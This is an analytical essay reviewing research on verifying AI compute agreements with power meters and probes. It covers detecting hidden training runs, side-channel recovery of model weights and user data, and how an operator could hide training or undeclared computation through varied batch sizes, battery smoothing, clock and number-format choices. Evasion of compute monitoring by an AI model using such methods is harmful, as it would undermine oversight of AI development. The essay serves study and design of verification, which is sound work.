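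Weights are much harder to recover. In the usual attack, the attacker runs the model on known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how that weight would affect the chip's power draw, and compares the prediction with many recordings of the actual draw. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated this attack on image-recognition models in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026). Without measurement noise, 5,000 recordings were enough to make a working copy of an eight-layer network, but 200,000 were too few for a 21-layer one. With realistic noise and more than 12 million recordings, the attack recovered only 34% of the weights it tried in the first layer of another network and under 2% in the second layer. Qaiss and colleagues consider their techniques unlikely to work on large language models.

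The number of recordings needed would not by itself protect the operator, because if a chip ran a model 100 times a second, a permanent probe would capture 12 million runs in about 34 hours. A better protection is that the verifier normally doesn't know the inputs. But if the operator sold public access to the model, the verifier could send its own prompts and match them to the recordings. The verifier also might not need to recover the full model from the recordings, since Qaiss and colleagues found that after recovering the first few layers, less data was needed to train an equivalent model.

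Users' data can also affect power draw. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied language models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of memory. From the power draw of a whole shared chip, they inferred the age of the person whose text the model had processed, without seeing the text or the model's replies. They knew the model, sent it repeated requests and calibrated the measurements beforehand, and the texts came from a synthetic collection. A verifier with only a probe would lack some of those advantages, but an operator that serves hospitals or ministries would still have reason to object to the probe.

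Refusing the probe would not remove all of these risks. *Kraken* (2026) reports that electromagnetic signals from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a consumer chip, could be observed at a distance. So an inspector with a suitable receiver might learn something just by being in the room.

### Would slower sampling help?

Gargiulo and Kulp tested how fast their detector must sample by discarding readings from the 930 ordinary recordings. Cutting the rate from about 9.8 million readings a second to 38,000 reduced accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The decline was uneven, since accuracy was lower (92.1%) at 76,000 readings a second. A verifier could apparently do without more than 99% of the readings and still recognise most undisguised training.

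Detecting disguised training may require a faster recorder. The added rule for diluted LoRA distinguishes an update from an idle chip partly by the idle chip's high-frequency noise, including a tone at 500,000 cycles per second. A recorder taking 38,000 readings a second cannot register that tone properly, so the rule might raise more false alarms or miss more updates.

The gain in confidentiality is also uncertain. Slower sampling blends many calculations into each reading, which should make individual weights and inputs harder to recover. But 38,000 readings a second is far above the rates at which *DeepTheft* and a study by Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered details of a model's architecture. Those attacks used different chips and models, so they don't establish a safe rate, but they suggest that any rate fast enough for this kind of detector would reveal some of a model's structure.

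Limiting what data leaves the instrument would protect the operator more than lowering its sampling rate. At the full rate, a five-second recording contains about 50 million readings, but Gargiulo and Kulp's forest uses only 30 features computed from them. A sealed recorder could compute those features, apply the added rule and delete the rest. The features would still reveal a little, because one of them measures how often the pattern of current repeats, which could indicate how long each training step takes. The verifier would also be unable to rescore the original recordings with a better detector, and an operator accused of training would have no recording with which to contest the verdict.

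## Can a detector that the operator knows in full still catch hidden training?

Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator that knows everything about the deployed detector and its meter except the random noise in the readings. This noise doesn't protect the detector as a secret key would. In the simulations, the signal from ordinary serving is about ten thousand times stronger than the noise at the frequencies that matter, so the operator could predict its own score quite well. If the detector works, it must be because the operator can't change what the meter records without sacrificing much.

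### The rhythm of synchronous training

Developers usually train large models *synchronously*, so no chip can start the next step until all of them have exchanged results. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled how this affects a data centre's power draw to find out whether it could disturb the electricity grid. In their model, the cycle of computing and exchanging repeats 0.5–1.5 times a second. Computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

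A *power spectrum* shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, called a *line*. Serving a model also makes the power fluctuate, but the mix of user requests changes at every step, so the fluctuations spread over many frequencies and produce no line.

The training line shifts in frequency. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can change the pace of the whole run for seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can therefore miss training even when nobody is trying to hide it.

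### Following the line

Kimpson and colleagues follow the line with a *Viterbi tracker*, a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It first cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and computes a spectrum for each. The result is a *spectrogram*, which shows how the spectrum changes over time. The tracker uses only frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, divided into 23 narrow bins.

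It then divides the power in each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, $L$, is 0 for a bin at the median and about 2.5 for a bin with twelve times the median power. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in the site's power from looking like a line.

Finally, the tracker looks for the path through the spectrogram that stays on bright bins without jumping around. If $k_j$ is the bin that the path occupies in frame $j$, and there are $N$ frames, the score is

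$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j} L_{k_j,j}-\lambda\sum_{j}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right].$$

The first sum increases with brightness, and the second subtracts a penalty for each change of frequency between frames. Kimpson and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so moving by one bin subtracts one point.

Here is a made-up example with three frames and three bins, in which the line rises by one bin per frame:

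| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The tracker works forward, keeping only the best path to each bin. In frame 2, the best path to the middle bin comes from the bottom bin and totals $2.5-1+2.2=3.7$. Arriving from the middle bin would give only 2.3. In frame 3, the best path to the top bin continues from there and totals $3.7-1+2.4=5.1$. No other path does better, so the score is $5.1/3=1.70$. A path that had to stay at one frequency could score at most $2.5/3=0.83$.

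Now suppose the bright spots come from serving and have no steady rhythm:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

Visiting the brightest bin in every frame adds 3.6 points but subtracts 4 in penalties. The best path stays at the bottom and scores $2.3/3=0.77$. The threshold in one of Kimpson and colleagues' set-ups is about 0.91, which would flag the first example but not the second. A full five-minute recording has about $10^{49}$ possible paths, but the tracker doesn't have to list them all because it keeps only 23 at each frame.

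### Detection when nobody hides

The tracker caught every simulated run when the rhythm typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, which is more than the full width of the search band. These rates are per five-minute window, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues estimated each detection rate from 200 recordings of training and 200 of serving, so only two false alarms determined the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

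An approximation of the best possible test caught every run using the average spectra of both kinds of work, which a real verifier wouldn't have. The tracker therefore loses at most four percentage points by assuming only that the line moves slowly.

The meter needed only two readings a second, far fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Each reading must also average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels out a one-second rhythm, and it reduced detection to 32% even at 20 readings a second. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

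### Eight ways to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then let the operator disguise its training in eight ways. For comparison, they ran two *fixed-frequency tests*, which look for a peak that stays at one frequency. The operator knows these tests as well as it knows the tracker. The table covers three of the disguises, and its last column gives the overhead of each at the setting that best hid the training from the fixed-frequency tests.

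| What the operator varies | Most windows hidden from the fixed-frequency tests | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of each cycle, at random | 88% | 24% | 159% |
| The pace of the run, gradually | 71% | 3% | 356% |
| The amount of work in each cycle | 88% | 55% | About 0 |

The other five were irregular slips in timing, a different rhythm within the search band, gentler transitions between phases, extra work during the pauses, and dilution. None of them hid a single window from the tracker at any setting. However, the operator diluted its main run only with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whereas a real operator would probably use serving.

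Varying the amount of work defeated the tracker only when the variation was most extreme. At every milder setting, the tracker caught at least 95% of windows. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a second extreme form that kept the average work per cycle at its normal level, and it hid 73% of windows. Refining the tracker to add up all possible paths instead of choosing the best one raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the second. Most of the hiding therefore comes from the disguise, not from a weakness in how the tracker chooses its path.

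Secrecy would do little to help a verifier who had chosen a poor feature, as the fixed-frequency tests show. The better of the two caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. Those runs were not designed to evade detection, so keeping the test secret could not have improved the result. The tracker, which was just as public, caught all of them.

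Secrecy might help the tracker a little. An operator who knew only that the verifier was looking for a rhythm might vary it moderately and be caught. An operator who knows the tracker in full would know that only extreme variation will work, but would also have to accept the drawbacks of varying it that much.

### How hiding roughly doubles the compute

Varying the work leaves the chips as busy as before, so throughput doesn't fall. The cost comes from less efficient learning. In each cycle, the model learns from a batch of data and then updates its parameters once. A bigger batch gives a more accurate update, but with diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard formula for the progress that one update makes, as a fraction of what it would achieve with unlimited data:

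$$h(B)=\frac{B}{B+B_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, counted in small units of data, and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the batch size at which returns start to diminish sharply. In the experiment, $B$ was normally 8 and $B_{\text{noise}}$ was about 14. A normal update therefore makes $8/22$, or 36%, of the ideal progress. An update on eight times as much data makes $64/78$, or 82%, so the operator uses eight times the compute for 2.3 times the progress.

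To measure the full effect, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens (pieces of text), using one chip. The disguised runs saw the same data in the same order as the honest runs and differed only in how much of it went into each update. To reach the same final loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) as the first extreme form of disguise, honest training needed about 109 million tokens, so the disguise required 267% more compute. For the second form, honest training needed about 207 million tokens, so the disguise required 93% more.

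The figure to use for a public detector is the compute needed for the most efficient disguise that works, which in these tests is a little under twice the normal amount. The usual summary of the results, 93–267% extra compute, overstates what hiding requires because it includes the first form. An informed operator would have no reason to use that form, since the second hides more windows and needs less compute. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the second form needed only 81% extra compute once they had tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised runs. They did not try this for the first form.

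It is uncertain whether this overhead would be the same for a large model. According to the formula, the first form would have an overhead of 184% if $B_{\text{noise}}$ were 8, but 53% if it were 128. An operator whose normal batches were small compared with $B_{\text{noise}}$ would lose much less by varying them. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and Kimpson and colleagues made only a limited search for schedules that hide training with less overhead.

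### A full day of watching

A disguise that hides 73% of windows leaves the other 27% exposed, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole days of disguised training and combined the evidence from all 288 windows in each day.

They kept a running evidence score that started at 1 and set off an alarm when it passed 1,000. To update it, they ranked each window's score against 5,000 windows of permitted work. If a share $p$ of those windows scored at least as high, they multiplied the evidence by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A score in the top 1% multiplies it by at least 5, while a median score multiplies it by about 0.7. If windows of permitted work are independent, the chance that an honest site sets off the alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, there were three false alarms.

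For runs using the first form, the test caught 68% within an hour and all of them within six hours. For the second form, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% after a day.

The test missed 26 of the 200 runs (13%). For 25 of those, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not have caught them however long it ran. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues drew at random. An operator who knows the tracker wouldn't have to leave the rhythm to chance. It could work out beforehand whether its run was likely to escape, although its model and hardware would limit which rhythms it could use. The 87% detection rate is therefore too optimistic for a well-prepared operator, even though the simulated operator nominally knew everything.

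An operator who knows the detector in full would still need nearly twice the compute to hide training from it. The detector would then mainly deter hidden training by making it less worthwhile. Gargiulo and Kulp also found a penalty for hiding training on a single chip, though their disguises reduced throughput instead of learning efficiency.

### Batteries between the chips and the meter

Energy storage could remove most of that slowdown. A battery could release power while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate, so the meter would show a nearly constant load while the chips trained at full speed. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not simulate it.

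Operators already have an innocent reason to install such batteries. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a study from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, warn that power swings from large training runs could damage power-station turbines. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued a rare alert requiring large data centres to address the risks. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that in November 2026 NERC and the grid operator PJM sent federal regulators proposals on computing loads. If the grid's rules encouraged operators to install batteries, a verifier could hardly treat one as evidence of cheating.

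The equipment may also be cheap. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, built a prototype that smooths the power of a rack, the cabinet that holds the chips. It cost about $0.35 per watt, which for a modern AI rack would be under 1.25% of the price of the rack. By their formula, the battery shrinks any swing faster than about

$$\frac{0.1}{2\pi}\approx 0.016\ \text{Hz},$$

and a swing at 1 Hz would keep only about 1.6% of its size. The tracker compares each frequency with its neighbours, so a smaller swing isn't automatically invisible. But a swing that has shrunk to 1.6% has only about one four-thousandth of its power in the spectrum. In the simulations, the random part of training's own power was only about a thousand times stronger than the meter noise. The noise would probably cover much of what was left, unless the verifier bought a quieter meter.

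If this worked, an operator could hide training by spending about 1% of the cost of the hardware, instead of using nearly twice the compute. That is a much greater threat to a public detector than anything the operator could learn by reading it.

The batteries' lifespan is disputed. Malik's sources describe some that needed replacing within months or even weeks. Jensen and colleagues predict a life of 10 to 60 years, based on an ageing model rather than observation. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) points to supercapacitors, which tolerate very frequent charging with little wear, and *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes combining them with batteries. Good smoothing isn't yet routine. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling large batteries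 for this purpose as an open challenge.

The verifier's best answer is to move the meter between the battery and the chips, where it would record the load before any smoothing. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for energy storage, so the verifier might need a meter in every rack. A site with 10,000 chips, at 72 to a rack, would need about 139 meters. This is far fewer than one probe per chip, but inspectors would have to enter the computer halls.

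Smoothing inside the chip seems less likely to defeat the tracker. NVIDIA lets operators of its GB200 chips set a minimum power level, so power falls less during pauses. Choukse and colleagues calculate that this still leaves swings of at least 20% of the chip's rated power. Setting a minimum resembles the disguise in which the operator fills the pauses with extra work, and the tracker caught every run that used that disguise.

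### Slow rhythms and no rhythm

All of the tracker's results come from simulated power readings. Ko and Zhu took their figures from published measurements but had no access to measurements from the newest data centres. The simulated serving has even less support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and could not check it against a real site. Their one-chip measurements don't make up for this, since a single chip has no other chips to wait for. The chip's rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%.

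Real training might be easier to detect than the simulated training if its power drops further. Jensen and colleagues report that an H100's power falls by 80% when it stops to communicate, compared with 30% in the simulations. But the swings might also be too slow for the tracker. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the power variation in one large run was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and say that swings can occur from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In a published trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their battery, the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds, so the tracker's 16-second frames are too short to contain one of these cycles.

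Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. They also argue that an operator who deliberately slowed the training rhythm would need larger batches, and the model would learn less from the same data. That argument doesn't apply to a run that is slow because it is large. Before relying on the tracker, a verifier would need recordings from real large runs to learn which frequencies to search.

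*Asynchronous training* is a more basic problem. If the chips don't wait for one another, they don't have to pause together, and the site's power may have no common rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues exclude this case. In their closest test, they tried three other detectors that combine several features on simulated runs with a very irregular rhythm. One caught every run, and the others caught 59% and 47%. But the simulated runs still alternated between computing and communicating, so these results may overstate how well the detectors would catch asynchronous training.

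Choukse and colleagues write that asynchronous training can currently make a model less accurate or slow its learning. They still urge developers to explore it because it would put less strain on the power grid. If honest developers solve the accuracy and speed problems, dishonest ones will also be able to hide training with fewer drawbacks, and a detector based on rhythm will catch less of it.

### Harmless work with the same rhythm

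The 1% false-alarm rate applies to serving that has no regular rhythm, but other permitted work does have one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a scientific program that repeats the same calculation, a power controller that switches back and forth, and user requests that arrive in regular waves. The three detectors that combine features flagged each in at least 97% of recordings. Running a large set of test questions through a finished model could also produce a regular cycle, because the chips repeat the same steps together.

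The day-long test would make matters worse for such a site. Two windows that each scored higher than all 5,000 reference windows would set off the alarm, so an innocent company could face an accusation after ten minutes.

Some of these rhythms would matter less at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues measured one that came from a single chip's power controller. Controllers on different chips aren't synchronized, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, it would be about 100 times the swing from one chip, while the swing from synchronous training would be 10,000 times larger.

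The verifier could list each site's other known harmless rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could train at one of those frequencies. It might therefore be worth keeping the list secret even when the detector is public, although the operator would already know much of it from running the site.

An alarm shows that something at the site has the rhythm of training. The verifier would then have to identify it, for instance by inspecting the site or placing a faster probe on a few chips to look for the optimizer update. Where an agreement allows small training runs, the verifier would also have to estimate the run's size, and a power meter is much less reliable for that.

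### Operators who will pay

Making evasion expensive deters only operators who care about the expense. A company competing for customers probably couldn't waste nearly half of its training compute and stay competitive. A government that thought its security depended on the model might accept a run that took 193 days instead of 100, or buy 93% more chips to finish on time.

Small runs pose a different problem because hiding them adds little delay. The 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. At full theoretical capacity, a thousand chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second would reach it in about 28 hours. Hiding that run would add roughly one more day, which would not stop someone planning an attack.

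Proposals for such operators focus on controlling the chips. A registry would record each chip's owner, and a location check would confirm that the chip hasn't moved, for example by timing its signed reply to a nearby server. Neither would show what the chip is computing, but both would make it harder to hide a large run, because the operator needs nearly twice as much computing capacity, and a verifier who knows how many chips a site has can ask what all of them are doing. A registry would help much less against the thousand-chip run, which could fit into two days of a large site's ordinary idle time.

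A remote kill switch could stop an operator who doesn't care about cost, but the verifier would first have to know about the hidden training. Kill switches would also be hard to negotiate, since China summoned NVIDIA over the mere suspicion that its chips contained one.

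## How much computation can a perfect power meter miss?

Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker to detect only whether a site is training a model. That isn't enough to check a limit on total operations or a rule that a site may run only a declared job. A cheating operator could do permitted work openly and extra work alongside it, so the verifier would have to find out how much computation took place in total.

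In what Baker and colleagues call *compute accounting*, the verifier estimates how many operations a site performed, subtracts the declared ones and asks about the rest. They suggest, among other methods, multiplying the chips' power draw by their efficiency, in operations per unit of energy, and adding up the result over time. But they warn that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, and that a reading may give only a "menu of options", with one count if the chip was training and another if it was serving.

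An operator could exploit power readings that fit more than one workload. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the readings from a second server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims it ran 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but it ran 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It has all the results it claimed, plus 200 undeclared operations. Baker and colleagues would therefore accept only claims that assign each job to the server that does it efficiently.

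In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham work out how much computation an operator could hide from a noiseless meter by choosing number formats, data values and clock speeds. Their measure, $\beta$, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter reading can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could have done at full capacity in the same period. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the operator could have hidden up to half the work the machine could have done at full capacity.

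### Why one energy total fits many workloads

A chip uses energy for an operation mainly when its transistors switch on or off. The operator's choices affect how many transistors switch and at what voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the effects of three of these choices (format, data and memory use) by multiplying matrices in 60 combinations of them on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip.

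| Operator's choice | Why it changes the energy per operation | Most expensive option compared with cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Shorter numbers need less circuitry | 13.5 times |
| Data values | Fewer transistors switch when successive numbers are alike | 1.88 times |
| Where the data sit | Fetching from distant memory takes more energy | 1.04 times |
| Clock speed | A faster clock needs a higher voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed) |

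The combination that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about 25 times as much as the 0.786 picojoules used by the most efficient one. Data location mattered little because multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched. It would probably matter more in work that is limited by memory.

Other researchers have also found that data values affect power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower when it multiplied random numbers than when it multiplied fixed ones. Each operation therefore took about 1.7 times as much energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) hypothesizes that random inputs make more bits flip. In another experiment that *Supercharging Olmo-core*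 cites, power changed by nearly 40% while the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. A verifier therefore could not have told from the running time which kind of data the work used.

The clock figure of 1.5 is the least certain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham couldn't set the clock on the cluster they used, so they estimated its effect from typical chip voltages. In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) varied the clock on A100s. Capping it at about half its maximum speed cut the energy a lightly loaded service needed for the same requests by about 47%, a factor of about 1.9. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.5, because it covers all the service's energy, not just the extra energy for each operation. But it shows that an operator could do its declared work with much less energy than a verifier might expect.

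### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The operator can hide work if its declared work uses less energy than the verifier has to allow for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can perform 100 operations in some period and the operator declares 50. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy, depending on choices the verifier can't observe. Overhead, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws, adds between 10 and 15 units. Each hidden operation uses 0.5 units.

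| Energy used | Honest operator | Operator with hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 declared operations | 75 | 50 |
| Overhead | 15 | 10 |
| 60 hidden operations | 0 | 30 |
| Total on the meter | 90 | 90 |

The honest operator ran its declared work in the way that uses the most energy. The cheating operator ran the same work in the way that uses the least, and used the energy it saved to run 60 more operations. The meter shows 90 in both cases. Energy therefore limits the hidden work to 60 operations, or 0.6 of the machine's capacity.

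The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. The declared work leaves half of the capacity free. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs twice as fast, the machine has room for 100 hidden operations, a capacity limit of 1.0. The operator has to stay within both limits, so $\beta$ is the smaller of the two, 0.6.

In symbols, the energy limit is

$$\beta_{\text{energy}}=\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}\,h+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C_{\text{max}}},$$

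and the full result is

$$\beta=\min\left[\beta_{\text{energy}},\ (1-h)\gamma\right].$$

$C_{\text{max}}$ is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period if it ran only the declared format, and $h$ is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ of energy, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation can use. $\Delta E_0$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead. The speed ratio $\gamma$ is the number of hidden operations the machine can perform in the time it takes to perform one declared operation. In the example, the two terms of the energy limit are $(0.5/0.5)\times0.5=0.5$ and $5/(0.5\times100)=0.1$.

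As the operator declares more work, it has more energy to save but less spare capacity for hidden work, so one limit rises and the other falls. The operator chooses how much to declare, so the verifier has to assume the worst case, which is where the two limits meet. In the example, they meet when the operator declares about 63% of capacity, and $\beta$ reaches 0.73. At 100%, no capacity is left for hidden work and $\beta$ is zero.

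### What an A100 could hide

For the A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and that the verifier can confirm this. The declared work then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast. To estimate the energy used by the hidden work, they ran a fixed declared job in 10-second windows, added different amounts of 8-bit work, and measured how much the energy rose per added operation. This excludes the power that the chip would have drawn anyway. They used the low end of the estimate, 0.51 picojoules per operation. After they allowed for a 5% measurement error, the overhead varied by 41.2 watts between a cold chip and one that had just finished heavy work.

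These values give a $\beta$ of 1.16 when the operator declares 42% of capacity. $\beta$ can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster than the 16-bit operations that define the machine's capacity. $\beta$ would be 0.91 with the speeds the chip reached in the experiments instead of NVIDIA's published peak speeds.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound. To reach it, an operator would have to combine the lowest overhead with the least energy per operation for both declared and hidden work, which may be impossible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore also looked for an amount that an operator could certainly hide. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that did the same number of declared operations using less energy and put the energy saved into hidden work. A run with hidden work passed if it used no more energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations. When the declared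 work took up 21.6% of capacity, the largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of a machine. The formula's upper bound for that level of declared work is 0.72, about 1.8 times as much.

The 0.41 counts operations, whether or not they are useful. The hidden ones used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, which computes nothing. When the same researchers ran part of a real language model in 8-bit numbers, it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, nearly five times as much. If hidden work used that much energy and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a $\beta$ of about 0.40 instead of 1.16. The experiment is good evidence that operations can't be counted from total energy use, but it does not show that anyone could hide 0.41 of a machine's worth of training.

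The energy savings on declared work also came partly from unrealistic data. Numbers resembling those in a real model took about as much energy to multiply as the most energy-intensive pattern tested, so an operator serving real users could save little by changing its data. It could save more by lowering the clock speed, which the experiments did not vary. If a slower clock reduced the lowest energy needed for declared work by the assumed factor of 1.5, and nothing else changed, $\beta$ would rise from 1.16 to about 1.28. The slower clock might also reduce the energy needed for hidden work, but it would leave less capacity for that work.

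### What each disclosure buys

The verifier can lower $\beta$ by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham add these facts and assumptions one at a time, and each row below includes all those from the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Where it comes from | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | The operator declares it and the verifier checks it | 1.16 |
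| Clock speed and data location | A trusted report, a rule or another sensor | No figure |
| Energy cost of the declared work | The verifier repeats the work on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much as the model tested | An assumption about the operator | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | An inference from the fact that it was working | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work gives the largest evidence-based reduction. The verifier runs the same operations on the same data and measures the energy they use, so the operator can no longer overstate the energy the work needed. A small uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Energy use differed by 2–3% among A100s, which would give a $\beta$ of 0.29–0.32. The 0.34 allows for a slightly larger difference, and a verifier using chips from another manufacturer might reach only about 0.54.

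However, this works only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the operator can run the declared work at a different speed, so the verifier's measurement doesn't apply, $\beta$ stays at about 1, and repeating the work achieves almost nothing. To establish the speed, the chip could sign a report of it, the site could lock its clocks, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham, nobody can deploy any of these methods yet. The 0.34 and the figures below it therefore describe what a future verifier might achieve.

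Locking the clocks would also increase an honest operator's energy use. Liu and colleagues built a system that adjusts the clock speed as often as every 20 milliseconds to match user demand. It reduced energy use by up to 34% without reducing throughput, although slightly more responses were late. A company using such a system would lose those savings if it had to run at one speed. It could record every change of speed instead, but the verifier would need a way to check the record.

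The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from the verifier's assumption about how the operator behaves, which the operator doesn't have to follow. The tests covered part of one trained model processing text, in two arrangements. They did not measure training, and a more efficient program might need less energy per operation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham also consider an operator whose hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, assuming nobody could train a competitive model with 8-bit integers. That would lower $\beta$ from 1.16 to 0.66 before any work is repeated. But developers are moving to shorter formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, with results close to those of an 8-bit version. A verifier who assumed 16-bit training could overestimate the energy used by each hidden operation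 and underestimate how many the machine could perform.

Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the operator reported the overhead through a channel the verifier trusted, $\beta$ would fall to 0.030.

Even a small $\beta$ can allow a lot of hidden computation at a large site. An A100 can perform at most $3.12\times10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them could perform about $2.7\times10^{25}$ in 100 days. If $\beta$ applied unchanged to the whole site, a value of 1.16 would allow about $3.1\times10^{25}$ hidden operations, roughly a third of the main reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. A value of 0.059 would allow about $1.6\times10^{24}$, which is 16 times the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The real figures could be quite different, because an operator with many chips can choose how to spread its work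 among them, and a meter on the building would also include cooling. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have not worked out a version of $\beta$ for a whole site.

### Does training's extra energy give it away?

A verifier who sees only total energy use can't distinguish training on one million tokens from serving three million, because both take about the same amount of arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training must be detectable because it uses three times as much energy as inference "for the same number of tokens processed", but that comparison requires a token count, which a power meter doesn't provide.

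Even if the verifier knew the number of tokens, training might not use three times as much energy as serving, despite needing three times the arithmetic, because energy use also depends on the number format. On the A100, the most energy-intensive 32-bit operation used about nine times as much energy as the most energy-intensive 16-bit one. Training in 16-bit numbers could therefore use about a third of the energy of serving the same tokens in 32-bit numbers. Few companies would serve a model so wastefully, but a verifier who hadn't checked the format couldn't rule it out.

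Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy will become a more important feature as operators learn to defeat the others. That seems doubtful for total energy, which an operator can keep at the expected level by doing its declared work with less energy. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* expresses a more general hope that detectors can rely on hardware physics instead of secrecy. The A100 measurements count against relying on energy totals, but not against relying on the pattern of power over time. The pause for the optimizer update and the rhythm of synchronous training are also physical effects, and hiding them took extra time or computation in the experiments.

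Changes in power draw over time might also help the verifier count operations. The derivation of $\beta$ assumes that the operator can freely change its energy per operation from moment to moment, which makes a detailed power trace no more useful for counting than the total energy. Real chips are limited in how fast their power and clock speed can change. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect that a verifier could narrow the range by modelling these limits, but they have not tried it.

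### What secrecy can't recover

The two operators in the invented example both produced a meter reading of 90, so any rule that uses only that reading has to flag both of them or neither. Hiding the rule, changing it every day or choosing it at random would not let the verifier catch the cheating operator more often than it accused the honest one.

If the verifier kept secret how much energy it allowed for honest work, the operator's planning could be slightly harder, and it might hide less computation to be safe. But the operator can measure on its own chips how much energy its declared work could plausibly have used. A verifier that secretly set a lower allowance would also flag honest operators whose work needed more energy than that.

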